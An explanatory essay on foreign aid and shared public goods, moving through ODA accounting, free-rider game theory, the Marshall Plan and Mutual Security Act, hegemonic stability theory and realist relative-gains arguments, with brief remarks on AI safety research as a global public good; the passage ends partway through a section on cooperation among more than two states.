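# Foreign aid, international order and the funding of shared public goods, from the Marshall Plan to AI safety

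## Aid, public goods and the question of who benefits

Governments regularly spend taxpayers' money on things that also benefit people in other countries. A rich country may pay for vaccines in a poorer one, for laboratories that detect new diseases, or for rebuilding its neighbours after a war. Its taxpayers can fairly ask why they should pay when the people who benefit abroad may never repay them. The answer depends a good deal on what the money buys and who else gains from it, and "aid" covers several different kinds of spending.

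The best-known example is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States sent money and goods to Western Europe from 1948 to help it recover from the Second World War. US Secretary of State George Marshall proposed it in 1947, and advocates of large spending abroad have invoked it ever since. Under some of the newest proposals, governments would jointly fund research into making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, and richer countries would help poorer ones use and govern the technology.

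### What counts as aid

In everyday use, aid is help that a government gives to another country, either as a grant, which the recipient does not repay, or as a loan on easier terms than a bank would offer. Bilateral aid goes from one government to a particular country. Multilateral aid goes to an international body such as the World Bank or a United Nations agency, which pools many governments' contributions and decides where to spend them.

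The official statistic, official development assistance (ODA), is narrower. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries, keeps this measure. Its Development Assistance Committee (DAC), the group of donor governments that writes the rules, first defined ODA in 1969. Under the current rules, set out in the OECD's *Official development assistance*, the money must come from a government or its agencies, and each transaction must have the economic development and welfare of developing countries as its main objective. It must also be concessional, meaning at least part of it is a gift.

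Grants are simple to count as aid. For a loan, the OECD calculates a "grant element", the share of the loan that amounts to a gift after discounting future repayments to their present value. A loan to the government of one of the poorest countries needs a grant element of at least 45% to qualify as official development assistance (ODA), while 10% is enough for an upper-middle-income country. Since the 2018 figures, only the gift portion has counted towards the headline total. A $100 million loan with a grant element of 45% adds $45 million to a donor's ODA once fully paid out.

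The rules for official development assistance (ODA) exclude military equipment and services, anti-terrorism work, most peacekeeping and anything a donor does to promote its own image. A donor may still benefit from ODA, as long as that is not the main aim. But much of what governments spend abroad for their own protection is not counted as aid, so aid figures are a poor guide to how much countries spend on shared security.

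DAC members gave $174.3 billion of ODA in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Bilateral aid made up $126.4 billion and multilateral aid $47.9 billion. Donors spent $23.0 billion of the total on refugees within their own borders. Total ODA was 23.1% lower in real terms than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record, and the United States accounted for three quarters of the drop.

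The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid, net of repayments, will fall a further 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014. The causes the OECD lists include tight budgets and pressure to spend more on defence. World military spending has meanwhile reached a record $2.9 trillion, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in EconoTimes's *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026). That is more than sixteen times the DAC's aid. Taxpayers are willing to pay for safety, and much of the argument over aid is about whether any of it counts as spending on safety.

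### Private, club and public goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the modern idea of rivalry to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and that of excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959.

A sack of rice is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A club good is excludable but not rival. The intelligence that members of an alliance share is a club good, since ten governments can read the same report as easily as two, while outsiders see nothing. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. National defence is the standard example: a resident of a defended country enjoys the protection without using it up, and the army could not leave her out if it tried. (Fish stocks are rival but hard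 to fence off, and economists call such things common-pool resources.)

A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach the whole world. In *What Are Global Public Goods?* (2021), the economist Moya Chin gives the metric system as an everyday example, because anyone may use it and one person's use doesn't make it less useful to others. The absence of smallpox is a more important example, because one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and a country that refused to help pay for eradication could not be denied the benefit.

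Once a non-rival good exists, letting another country use it costs nothing, so shutting that country out wastes a benefit. But if the good is also non-excludable, charging for it is difficult, because a government has little reason to contribute when its country will get the good anyway.

Few goods fit these categories perfectly, and a good can move from one to another. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let broadcasters block people who had not paid. A scientific idea is hard to contain once its author publishes it, but a patent can restrict its use for a time. Whether a discovery becomes a public good or a club good therefore depends partly on a decision that its funder can often make in advance.

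### Two payoff tables

A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other side's loss, as when two states divide a fixed amount of territory.

| Division | State A | State B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A takes two units from B | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| A takes everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Because the total never changes, one state can gain only if the other loses. In the second row, A gets 2 more than it would from an even split, and B gets 2 less. Neither state has any reason to help the other in this case. If B wants help to strengthen its position, A should refuse, however little the help would cost.

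A situation is positive-sum when both sides can gain. Suppose each of two states can pay 3 for a disease surveillance system, with clinics that report unusual clusters of illness and laboratories that identify the cause. Each system is worth 2 to each state, because an outbreak that doctors catch early in one country is less likely to reach the other. The table shows each state's net gain or loss.

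| | State B pays | State B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pays** | A: +1, B: +1 | A: −1, B: +2 |
| **State A does not pay** | A: +2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If both pay, each spends 3 and benefits from two systems worth 2 apiece, for a net gain of 1. If only A pays, A spends 3 and gets a benefit of 2, for a net loss of 1, while B gains 2 and spends nothing.

If B pays, A gains 1 by paying too and 2 by keeping its money. If B does not pay, A loses 1 by paying and nothing by keeping its money. A does better by keeping its money in either case, and so does B. Each would gain 1 if both paid, but neither pays and both end up with 0, so a positive-sum project can go unfunded.

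Enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people and a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the bill, each would gain 25. Yet each prefers to let the other pay, so the station never goes on air. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table also shows where a payment from one state to the other could help. Suppose B will not build a system by itself, and A gives it 1.5 towards the cost. Each state then gets 2 from the system. B spends 3 and receives 1.5, while A spends 1.5, so each has a net gain of 0.5. An accountant would record A's payment as aid to B, even though A has bought something for itself. The bargain works only if B would not have built the system anyway and does build it once it has the money, and both conditions are hard to check from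 abroad.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that the problem can disappear when there are only two parties and they can agree to act together or not at all. Two states might do this with a simple treaty. Garrett Cullity's replacement entry, which has the same title, gives three conditions under which the incentive to hold back arises: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, its own contribution probably costs it more than it gets back, and its decision has little effect on what the others do. The third condition is much more likely to hold among nearly two hundred states than between two.

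Governments solve the problem within a country by taxing people. No world body can tax states, as Chin points out, and this is a large part of why countries fund their armies more readily than the fight against climate change. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, developed countries committed to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance, but Chin notes that funding still fell chronically short because the agreement had little power to enforce contributions. She adds that the benefit of a public good is often small for each beneficiary and far in the future, while countries must pay for it now.

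In 2026, donors found money to fight Ebola after the danger had become visible, having cut the health budgets that might have caught it earlier. The OECD's June projections have health aid to the Democratic Republic of the Congo falling by 46.6% between 2024 and 2026, to $208.9 million, and health aid to Uganda by 53.5%, to $234.8 million. Both countries were then fighting Ebola. According to Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation*, the United States had reportedly deployed $370 million in health and humanitarian support to the region and committed another $500 million to the Ebola response. Together, these sums are nearly double the health aid that the OECD expected all DAC donors to give the two countries that year. The comparison is rough, because health aid pays for much besides surveillance and the OECD estimated the country figures from earlier spending patterns.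 These figures also don't show that the cuts helped the outbreak to spread.

### When the donor's own gain is enough

A state will sometimes pay for a public good even when others free ride. If each system in the surveillance example were instead worth 4 to A, perhaps because A has busy airports and an ageing population, A would gain 1 by paying 3 for a system alone. B would still contribute nothing and gain 2. A might resent that, but it would be worse off if it refused to pay.

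The gain to A in this example is a security return, which is the reduction in expected harm to a donor that results from its spending abroad. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a hypothetical epidemic that would cost a donor $50 billion and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year represents an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A programme that halves that chance is worth $500 million a year to the donor. If the programme costs $200 million, the benefit to the donor's taxpayers exceeds the cost even if no other country contributes.

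Because that definition counts only what the money "brings about", the security return is close to zero if another donor would have paid for the same programme, however useful the programme may be. The return can also be negative, for instance when the money strengthens a government that later turns hostile. In practice nobody knows the probabilities nearly as precisely as in the example, and it is easy to claim a security return without estimating one. When the OECD (2026) announced the fall in aid that April, its press release appealed to donors to give more, "also for longer-term global security". More aid may well improve security, but that is a claim about cause and effect and needs evidence.

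### Three purchases under one name

Much confusion about aid arises because the word covers three kinds of spending. In one kind, a government transfers resources to a single country, for example to pay for school meals or a rural clinic. Most of the benefit stays in that country, and the natural test is whether the recipients' lives improve.

A government may instead pay for a good that all countries share. The money can be spent in one place, such as a laboratory in Kampala, and still benefit every country, so the location of the spending does not show whether the good is local or shared. For shared goods, it matters whether the good would have existed without the payment and whether other beneficiaries are paying their share. *Global public goods for health* applies this distinction to health spending, arguing that as economies grow, there may be less need for aid to cover basic care and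 a relatively greater need to finance the goods that every country uses.

A government may also pay for a good it shares only with its allies, such as joint air defence. Outsiders get little or nothing, and members can control free riding more easily because they can threaten to expel a country that does not contribute.

Real programmes mix the three. Ukraine received $44.9 billion of ODA from DAC members in 2025, including money from the European Union's institutions. This was the largest amount that any country has received in one year, and well above the $28.1 billion that went to all of the least developed countries together. None of it paid for weapons, which ODA rules forbid, and the people it supports are living through a war. But keeping the Ukrainian state running arguably also serves the security of its European neighbours, and this very likely influenced the size of the sum.

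The proposals on AI need the same sorting. AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and limiting the harm they can do, for example by testing whether a system will help a user build a weapon. Some people describe AI safety as a global public good because every country can use a published testing method without using it up. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presented a joint statement by leading scientists from East and West in those terms. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked how well the label fits. One difficulty they raise is that a few countries build the most advanced systems while most only use them, so a handful of decision-makers control much of what cooperation can achieve. Another is "safety-capability entanglement", which means that safety work is hard to separate from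 work on making systems more powerful. A government that funds safety research can also keep its findings secret, as a private advantage, or share them only with allies, as a club good.

AI capacity building means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use, test and govern AI. Much of this help benefits only the country that receives it, because computing time that one researcher uses is unavailable to others. It would also benefit other countries, as disease surveillance does, if a better-equipped government noticed dangerous uses of AI sooner and warned them.

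### Four considerations

Arguments over whether to fund foreign aid and shared public goods depend on four considerations, one of which is the donor's own security. If spending abroad lowers the donor's expected losses by more than it costs, a government can defend it even to voters who don't care about foreigners.

The rival's objection is that a state may care about the gap between itself and a competitor as well as its own gains. In the surveillance table, a state that pays alone ends up at −1 while its neighbour is at +2, and if the neighbour is a rival, that three-point gap may matter more to the paying state than the diseases. Even the outcome in which both gain can look bad to a government that expects the other side to turn its share into military strength.

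The public-goods argument starts from the case where neither of two states pays and both are worse off than if both had paid. On this view, governments should commit jointly to paying, because nothing gets funded if each waits for the others.

A different argument for aid is based on need. On this argument, a person who could be saved from malaria for a small sum has a claim to help whether or not the donor gets anything in return. The money should then go wherever it relieves the most suffering, which may be a country with no bearing on the donor's safety.

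## The case for aid as an investment in order and security

Some taxpayers will pay to relieve suffering abroad. To persuade the rest, governments have usually argued that helping other countries makes the donor safer. George Marshall gave the classic version of that argument when he proposed the Marshall Plan at Harvard on 5 June 1947.

In the speech, reproduced in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Speech*, Marshall begins with the trade between farms and cities. Europe's factories were making too few goods for farmers to buy, so farmers had little reason to sell food for money they could not use. They turned cropland over to grazing, fed grain to their animals and kept what their families needed. Cities ran short of food and fuel, governments spent scarce foreign currency on importing both, and too little remained for reconstruction. A shipment of grain would have fed people for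 a few months without restoring the trade between farms and cities. He wanted "a cure rather than a mere palliative", and he expected Europe to need substantial help for three or four years.

He then connected Europe's recovery to American interests. Without economic health there could be "no political stability and no assured peace", and he thought the consequences for the US economy should be obvious to everyone. Under Secretary of State William Clayton, whose memoranda fed into the speech, warned more bluntly that "there will be revolution" if living standards kept falling.

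Marshall named no enemy, describing the policy as directed "not against any country or doctrine but against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos". But he also warned that the United States would oppose parties seeking to profit politically from misery, and he told Congress that the plan would limit the spread of Soviet influence. The Marshall Foundation credits the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with undermining the last important opposition in Congress. The Senate approved the plan by 69 votes to 17 in March, and the House by 329 to 74 in April. Congress was therefore voting on two security arguments, preventing chaos and containing a rival. These can favor different recipients, because the countries whose economies are collapsing are not always the ones where the rival is gaining ground.

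### Four premises

Marshall's argument, like most later versions of it, needs four premises:

1. Disorder abroad produces threats to the donor.
2. Money can reduce that disorder.
3. The donor's own share of the benefit is greater than the cost.
4. Repeated dealings make cooperation self-enforcing, so the donor does not have to keep buying it.

The claim about disorder is plainly true of some countries but doubtful for others, since many poor and badly governed states threaten nobody beyond their neighbours. Marshall himself qualified the claim about money. He did not think the United States could revive Europe by itself, so he insisted that Europeans draw up a joint programme and say what they would contribute. The economist Charles Kindleberger, who helped design the plan, later called it "necessary" but "not sufficient" for Europe's recovery, and the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing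 the Marshall Plan* endorses that judgement. Without the premise about self-enforcement, aid for the sake of order is an annual expense, and the donor has to decide each year whether it is still worth paying.

### Security as the legal purpose of aid

Four years after Marshall's speech, the U.S. *Mutual Security Act of 1951* declared that the purpose of American military, economic and technical aid was to maintain the country's security and promote its foreign policy. Congress also added this purpose to the law behind the Marshall Plan and to a 1950 law on technical help for poorer countries.

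The Act set these ceilings for the 1952 fiscal year, in millions of dollars:

| Region | Military | Economic and technical |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,028.00 | 1,022.00 |
| Near East and Africa | 396.25 | 160.00 |
| Asia and Pacific | 535.25 | 282.50 |
| American republics | 38.15 | 21.25 |
| Total | 5,997.65 | 1,485.75 |

Four fifths of the money was military, and even the economic aid for Europe could go towards arms production. The rest had a wide range of permitted uses, including up to $50 million to the United Nations for Palestinian refugees, up to $50 million for resettling refugees in Israel, and up to $55 million for producing raw materials that the United States lacked.

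In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1951), President Harry Truman rejected the idea that the free world was engaged only in an arms race. He listed seeds, fertiliser, irrigation pumps and medical supplies among the things the Act would buy, and said that the United States depended on its partners' efforts as much as they depended on American ones. Congress had put a similar idea into the rules by requiring any country that received military aid to make the full contribution to the common defence that its manpower, resources and stability allowed. This condition was meant to prevent free riding. It also strengthened the claim that the donor's benefit would exceed its cost, because each American dollar was supposed to be matched by some allied effort.

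Truman had planned to leave economic aid with the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his message to Congress. Congress instead abolished the agency and put a single Director for Mutual Security in charge of both military and economic programmes. Mutual security then dominated American aid policy for a decade, according to EBSCO's *United States Inaugurates Mutual Security Program*.

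### A leading state

An alliance can exclude members who do not pay, but a stable world economy benefits every trading country whether or not it contributes, so it is harder to see who would pay for it. Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that one powerful state has to pay.

Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the slump that began in 1929 on "British inability and United States unwillingness" to stabilise the system, in a passage that Barry Eichengreen and Bradford DeLong quote in their *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. On his account, a stabilising country keeps its market open to goods that producers elsewhere are desperate to sell, lends abroad for the long term when others cut back, and supplies cash to banks in a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which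 could, did not yet see them as its job.

The banking crisis of 1931 illustrates the harm done by the lack of a leader. It began in Vienna, a minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin and then to London and New York, because German banks had deposits in Vienna, London banks had lent to Germany, and investors everywhere began to wonder which bank would fail next. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, recalled that the newly founded Bank for International Settlements tried to organise rescue loans for Austria but was too small, while the Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more. Each country then protected itself, which left them all worse off.

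Political scientists built hegemonic stability theory on this account. The theory holds that the international system stays orderly when a hegemon, a state much more powerful than the others, is able and willing to pay for the order. *Thinking Historically About Mark Carney's Davos Comments About Global Public Goods*, a historian's post on the blog The Past Speaks, says a hegemon needs both capacity and a stake in the system. The state with busy airports that would pay for disease surveillance even if its neighbour paid nothing is in this position.

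The theory rests on only three cases: British leadership before 1914, no leader between the wars, and American leadership after 1945. Other things also changed between those periods. Kindleberger wrote in 1988 that the better outcome after 1945 might have come from American leadership, from improved economic knowledge, or from both. He also noticed that governments often debate two policies and then adopt both, which "spoils the experiment" for anyone trying to learn which one worked. Moreover, a country could do much of what Kindleberger wanted from a leader while giving little aid, because keeping a market open or lending to a bank doesn't require a grant.

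### How repeated dealings change the incentive

Kindleberger worried about what would happen when the leading country tired of its role. The argument that cooperation can continue anyway depends on countries dealing with each other many times rather than once.

In the disease surveillance example, two states each gain 1 if both pay, but neither pays, because each could gain 2 by leaving the other to pay. Now suppose they face the same choice every year, and each will pay until the other fails to, then stop for good.

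Let *d* be the weight that a state puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. A government that cares little about the future, or expects the arrangement to collapse, has a low *d*. If both keep paying, the gains to each are worth 1 + *d* + *d*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets 2 this year and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good as cheating when

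1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

If *d* is 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 10 to each state and cheating is worth 2. If *d* is 0.3, cooperation is worth only about 1.4, which is less than 2, so a self-interested state cheats. "Self-enforcing" means that the only punishment for cheating is the loss of future cooperation, without a court or police force.

One side still has to pay in the first year without knowing what the other will do. *International cooperation in economic and security affairs* cites a 1981 article by the political scientist Robert Axelrod on this problem of the "nice" egoist, a self-interested player who makes the first cooperative move. An aid donor is often in the same position. If *d* is 0.9, paying first brings 10 if the other state follows the rule and loses 1 if it never pays. Keeping the money brings 2 in the first case and nothing in the second. Paying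 first is therefore the better bet if the chance that the other state follows the rule is greater than one in nine.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the others never to pay, none will, and that outcome is just as self-enforcing as cooperation. Cooperation also breaks down if everyone knows which year is the last, because no state has a reason to pay that year, or therefore the year before, and so on back to the first. Among many states, the threat to stop paying is also hard to target, because a government that stops paying to punish one cheat hurts everyone who paid.

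States must also be able to see who has cheated. Suppose a state can cheat for two years before the other side finds out. It then gets the payoff of 2 twice before the punishment starts, and the weight it must place on the future to stay honest rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A slow or unreliable inspection system can therefore destroy an agreement that both sides would have kept with better inspections.

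### Institutions that outlast their founder

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions are valuable even though they can rarely force a state to do anything. Their rules define what counts as cheating, their reports reveal who has cheated, and their regular meetings make the next agreement easier to reach. Building such an institution is hard and may take a hegemon, but maintaining one is easier, so states may continue to cooperate through it after the hegemon has declined. This position, known as liberal institutionalism, holds that states are self-interested but can still cooperate.

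John Ikenberry, another political scientist, argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state has reason to limit its own power through institutions because its dominance will fade. A country that has just won a great war can dictate terms for a while, but weaker states will resist and wait for it to weaken. If it accepts limits and gives them a voice, they have a reason to stay, and it keeps a favourable order when it can no longer impose one. On this view, spending on order is an investment that a state makes while it is strong and benefits from later. Marshall's demand that Europeans write the recovery programme fits this logic well.

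The title of Kindleberger's review of Keohane's book, *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* (1986), fairly describes their disagreement. Kindleberger had written in 1973 that giving international institutions real authority was the most attractive future and perhaps the least likely. Fifteen years later he still doubted that they could replace a leader in an emergency. He wrote that the International Monetary Fund took too long to decide, when a lender of last resort may have to act within hours.

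The euro crisis offers some evidence for both sides. In June 2012 Eichengreen and DeLong warned that Europe was repeating 1931 and had no hegemon, because Germany was unwilling to lead and the European Central Bank did not believe it had the authority to rescue distressed markets. The next month the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the panic in government bond markets subsided. An institution had done the job that Kindleberger assigned to a leading state. But the German government had acquiesced, and the bank might not have succeeded against determined German opposition.

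Institutions have been much less successful at keeping their richest members paying. None of the bodies the United States helped to found could prevent its 2025 aid cuts.

In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright argued more broadly that human history tends towards larger and more complex positive-sum arrangements, from bands of hunters to states and then to a world economy. New technologies, such as writing and money, let more people gain from dealing with one another, and societies that organise to collect those gains tend to outgrow or absorb those that do not. If he is right, a state that refuses every deal that also benefits others will eventually fall behind those that accept them. But Wright also recognised that war has given people a powerful reason to cooperate within their own group. The Mutual Security Act is a good example, since it bound many countries together against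 one enemy. Wright's argument also describes a tendency over thousands of years, so it gives a finance minister little help in deciding whether one programme is worth its cost this year.

### The security test

In 2013 General James Mattis, then in charge of US forces in the Middle East, told Congress that if it did not fund the State Department fully, "then I need to buy more ammunition". A US senator later quoted the line back to him when he was secretary of defence in an administration that wanted to cut foreign assistance by 30%.

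Mattis treated diplomacy and weapons as two ways of buying safety. If they are, a government should move money towards whichever reduces danger more per dollar. His remark carries some weight because generals do not usually lobby for another department's budget. But he gave no estimate, and "fully" could mean almost any amount. The State Department also spends money on embassies and visas, so someone can support its budget without supporting aid.

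To compare the two kinds of spending, a government needs an estimate of what each dollar does to the expected harm. For a programme abroad, the test is to spend if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*,

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of some harm because of the programme, *L* is what the donor would lose if the harm occurred, and *C* is the cost to the donor. The left-hand side is the security return, so losses in other countries do not count in *L*.

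Suppose a country faces a possible loss of $3 trillion, perhaps from a severe pandemic or a major war, and is considering a $3 billion programme to reduce the risk. The programme breaks even if Δ*p*, the reduction in the probability of the loss, is $3 billion divided by $3 trillion, or 0.1 percentage points, such as a cut from 1% to 0.9%. When the possible loss is this large, even a very small reduction in risk pays for an expensive programme. The $3 billion is also only about a thousandth of what the world spends on its armed forces in a year.

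Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because budgets are limited and another programme might achieve twice the reduction for the same money. The test also leaves out what a rival gains from the programme, which a government may care about.

### What the test lets through

The same arithmetic gives very different answers when the assumption about Δ*p* changes. Here is the $3 billion programme again:

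| Assumed fall in probability | Expected loss avoided | Net return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $0.3 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| 0.05 points | $1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 0.1 points | $3 billion | 0 |
| 0.2 points | $6 billion | +$3 billion |
| 1 point | $30 billion | +$27 billion |

Nobody can observe which row is right. A year without the disaster proves very little, since there was a 99% chance of that anyway. Detecting a fall in yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 150,000 years of records with the programme and as many without it. This kind of evidence therefore can't settle a dispute between an official who wants the money and assumes a reduction of 0.2 points and an opponent who assumes 0.05.

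A test that depends on such a number can be used to justify almost any spending. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Mutual Security Act of 1956* (1956), a report on that year's aid bill, states that all the programmes in the bill were designed to promote the security of the United States and the free world. Yet the committee authorised $1,109 million less than the administration requested, a cut of almost a quarter. That it could cut so much and still describe every programme as promoting security suggests that the description did little to decide how much to spend.

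The test can also favour friendly dictators. Under the 1951 Act, the president could send economic aid only after finding that it would strengthen American security and promote world peace. The recipient had to promise to help maintain peace and reduce international tension, but the eligibility rules did not require it to hold elections or treat its citizens decently. *Mutual Security Act (1951)*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes the Act's ideological purpose as the defence of democracy, yet explains that "friendly nations" meant those opposed to communism. A dictator could meet that description, and could promise a military base without parliamentary approval.

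Iran was one of three Near Eastern countries that the Act named for military aid. In 1953 the United States helped to overthrow its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and then supported the shah until the revolution of 1979 brought a hostile government to power. In a hypothetical case, backing a ruler lowers the donor's yearly risk of a $3 trillion loss by 0.2 percentage points for ten years, and his fall then raises it by 0.3 points for twenty. Without discounting, the donor avoids $60 billion of expected loss and later incurs $180 billion. The policy fails the test if the government counts all thirty years, but a minister who counts only the first ten will approve it.

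A longer horizon solves only part of the problem. If a regime tortures its people and never endangers the donor, the suffering adds nothing to *L*. A donor that refuses to support such a regime is acting on a moral principle that the formula leaves out.

### Counting intermediate results

Defenders of security spending reply that a donor can measure steps toward safety even when it cannot observe the probability of a disaster. Inspectors can count the stores of weapons material that have proper locks, guards and inventories. Health officials can record how many days pass between the first case of a disease and the laboratory result that identifies it.

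Suppose a country has 100 poorly guarded stores of nuclear material, each with a 0.1% chance of a theft in a given year, and each theft has a 10% chance of leading to an attack that costs the donor $3 trillion. The yearly probability of an attack is then about 100 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1%. A $3 billion programme that secures ten of the stores lowers that probability by 0.1 percentage points. This saves the donor an expected $3 billion a year, so the programme breaks even within the first year. If the stores stay secure for ten years and nobody would have secured them otherwise, it returns about ten times its cost.

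Two of the three numbers in that calculation are still estimates, but they concern narrower questions than "how much safer will we be?", and experts can compare them with records of past thefts and smuggling cases. An auditor can check the third, the number of stores, directly. If she finds that the guards have left, the donor knows it isn't getting the protection it paid for and can stop funding it.

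Officials may chase whatever is easiest to count. A programme could report hundreds of new locks on buildings that thieves have little reason to enter, or thousands of laboratory tests in a region where outbreaks rarely start. Donors can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which sites matter most and paying independent inspectors to check them.

This reply is strongest for programmes that target a specific danger and have a known way of reducing it. It is much weaker for a general grant to keep a friendly government in power. The donor can count the money it sent and the roads that the government built, but it can't tell from either figure whether the government would have fallen without the grant, or whether its successor would have been dangerous. The estimate of Δ*p* therefore depends largely on the judgement of the officials who want to make the grant.

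## The case against paying for other countries' gains

The security test counts what the donor might lose and what it pays, but ignores what other countries gain. Many scholars of international politics think this is a serious omission, because a country that benefits from the programme may one day use those gains against the donor. Other critics are more concerned about waste, and think taxpayers should get something definite for money spent abroad but mostly don't. A government can accept one objection without the other, since spending that helps no rival can still be poor value for money.

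### Who gains more

The worry about rivals comes from realism, a school of thought that explains world politics through competition between states for power and safety. Kenneth Waltz set out its best-known modern version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that states are the main actors, that no authority stands above them (anarchy), and that they want above all to survive. As fellow realist John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz thought states would therefore try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, because an advantage improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing it.

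On this view, a state can't judge a deal by its own profit alone. Waltz, quoted in an Open University course on China and the United States, wrote that even large gains for both sides will not bring about cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". In political science, a state's absolute gain is what it gets from a deal, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its rival.

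Joseph Grieco used this idea against Keohane and Axelrod in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). They had treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and good inspections can reduce cheating. Grieco replied that a partner can keep every promise and still come out further ahead, which no inspector can prevent. He valued a deal as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the weight that the state puts on the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

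Suppose a deal would bring a state a gain of 10 and its rival a gain of 12. The gap is 2, so U = 10 − 2k, and the state is better off cooperating as long as k is below 5. If the rival would gain 30 instead, U = 10 − 20k, and the state is better off cooperating only if k is below 0.5.

A k of 5 is very high. A state that refuses the first deal gives up 10 to deprive its rival of 12, or about 83 cents for every dollar the rival loses. Few governments treat their trading partners this way, though many have gone further against wartime enemies. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, but larger between old adversaries, in matters of security, and where a state could easily turn its gains into power.

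Even a modest *k* makes it harder to sustain cooperation over time. In the disease surveillance example, each state gains 1 a year if both pay, and a state that cheats gains 2 once while the other loses 1. Under Grieco's formula, cheating is worth 2 + 3*k*, because the cheat also values its three-point lead. Paying every year is still worth 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the weight on next year's gains. For cooperation to last, *d* must be at least 0.5 if *k* is 0, 0.8 if *k* is 1, and 0.875 if *k* is 2. Rivals therefore need much more confidence than friends that an agreement will last.

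In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) turned this into a general case against relying on international bodies. He argued that states fear each other because any of them may use force and none can be sure of another's intentions, so they seek as much relative power as they can get. But he wrote that he was "not suggesting that relative-gains considerations make cooperation impossible" (quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Institutions (Week 5)*).

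Slenzok objects in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that offensive realism treats national survival as an absolute goal and neglects scarcity. Ordinary budgets are evidence for his objection, because governments accept some risk of invasion every year to pay for schools and pensions. A government that makes such trade-offs will also accept a rival's lead if its own gain is large enough.

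### What happens without the deal

Before refusing a deal, a state also needs to ask what will happen if it refuses. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of an alliance. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more than it does, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

The same reasoning applies when the rival has other partners, because refusing a deal to hold back a rival makes sense only if the refusal will hold it back. Suppose the deal is again worth 10 to the state and 12 to the rival, but the rival can gain 8 from another partner if the state refuses. Refusing is then worth −8k to the state, which is worse than the 10 − 2k it gets from accepting, whatever the value of k.

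Lieshout also found that the formula is more permissive than Grieco's description of realism. Grieco wrote that a state will decline to cooperate if it expects its partner to gain more. But under the formula, if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 0.5, so the state should accept a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much. The formula is more plausible, since states often sign unequal deals.

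States can also change the terms. If the rival hands over 1 of its 12, each side gets 11 and the gap disappears. Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, called the question of relative gains "muddled" and argued that institutions help by supplying information and making commitments more credible. But states also compete over the terms. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for political science students, points out that when two states divide something, more for one always means less for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed. India may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but it got less territory than it wanted.

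The country that receives foreign aid usually isn't the donor's rival. A clinic in Malawi makes Malawians healthier, and Malawi can't threaten a rich donor. The W in Grieco's formula should therefore be the gain to the donor's actual competitor, which in this case is close to nothing.

Sometimes a donor can set its rival back by giving. Suppose a programme costs 3 and brings the donor 2 in security, a net loss of 1, but denies the rival influence worth 4. Then U = −1 − k(−4 + 1), or −1 + 3k, and the programme is worthwhile if k is above a third. Congress reasoned roughly this way when it voted for the Marshall Plan to contain the Soviet Union. Concern about relative gains can therefore count for or against aid, depending on who would benefit if the donor did not give.

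### More than two states

Grieco's formula includes only one rival. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two. When two states cooperate, both gain relative to the rest, so a state that refuses an unequal deal may fall behind countries that accept one.

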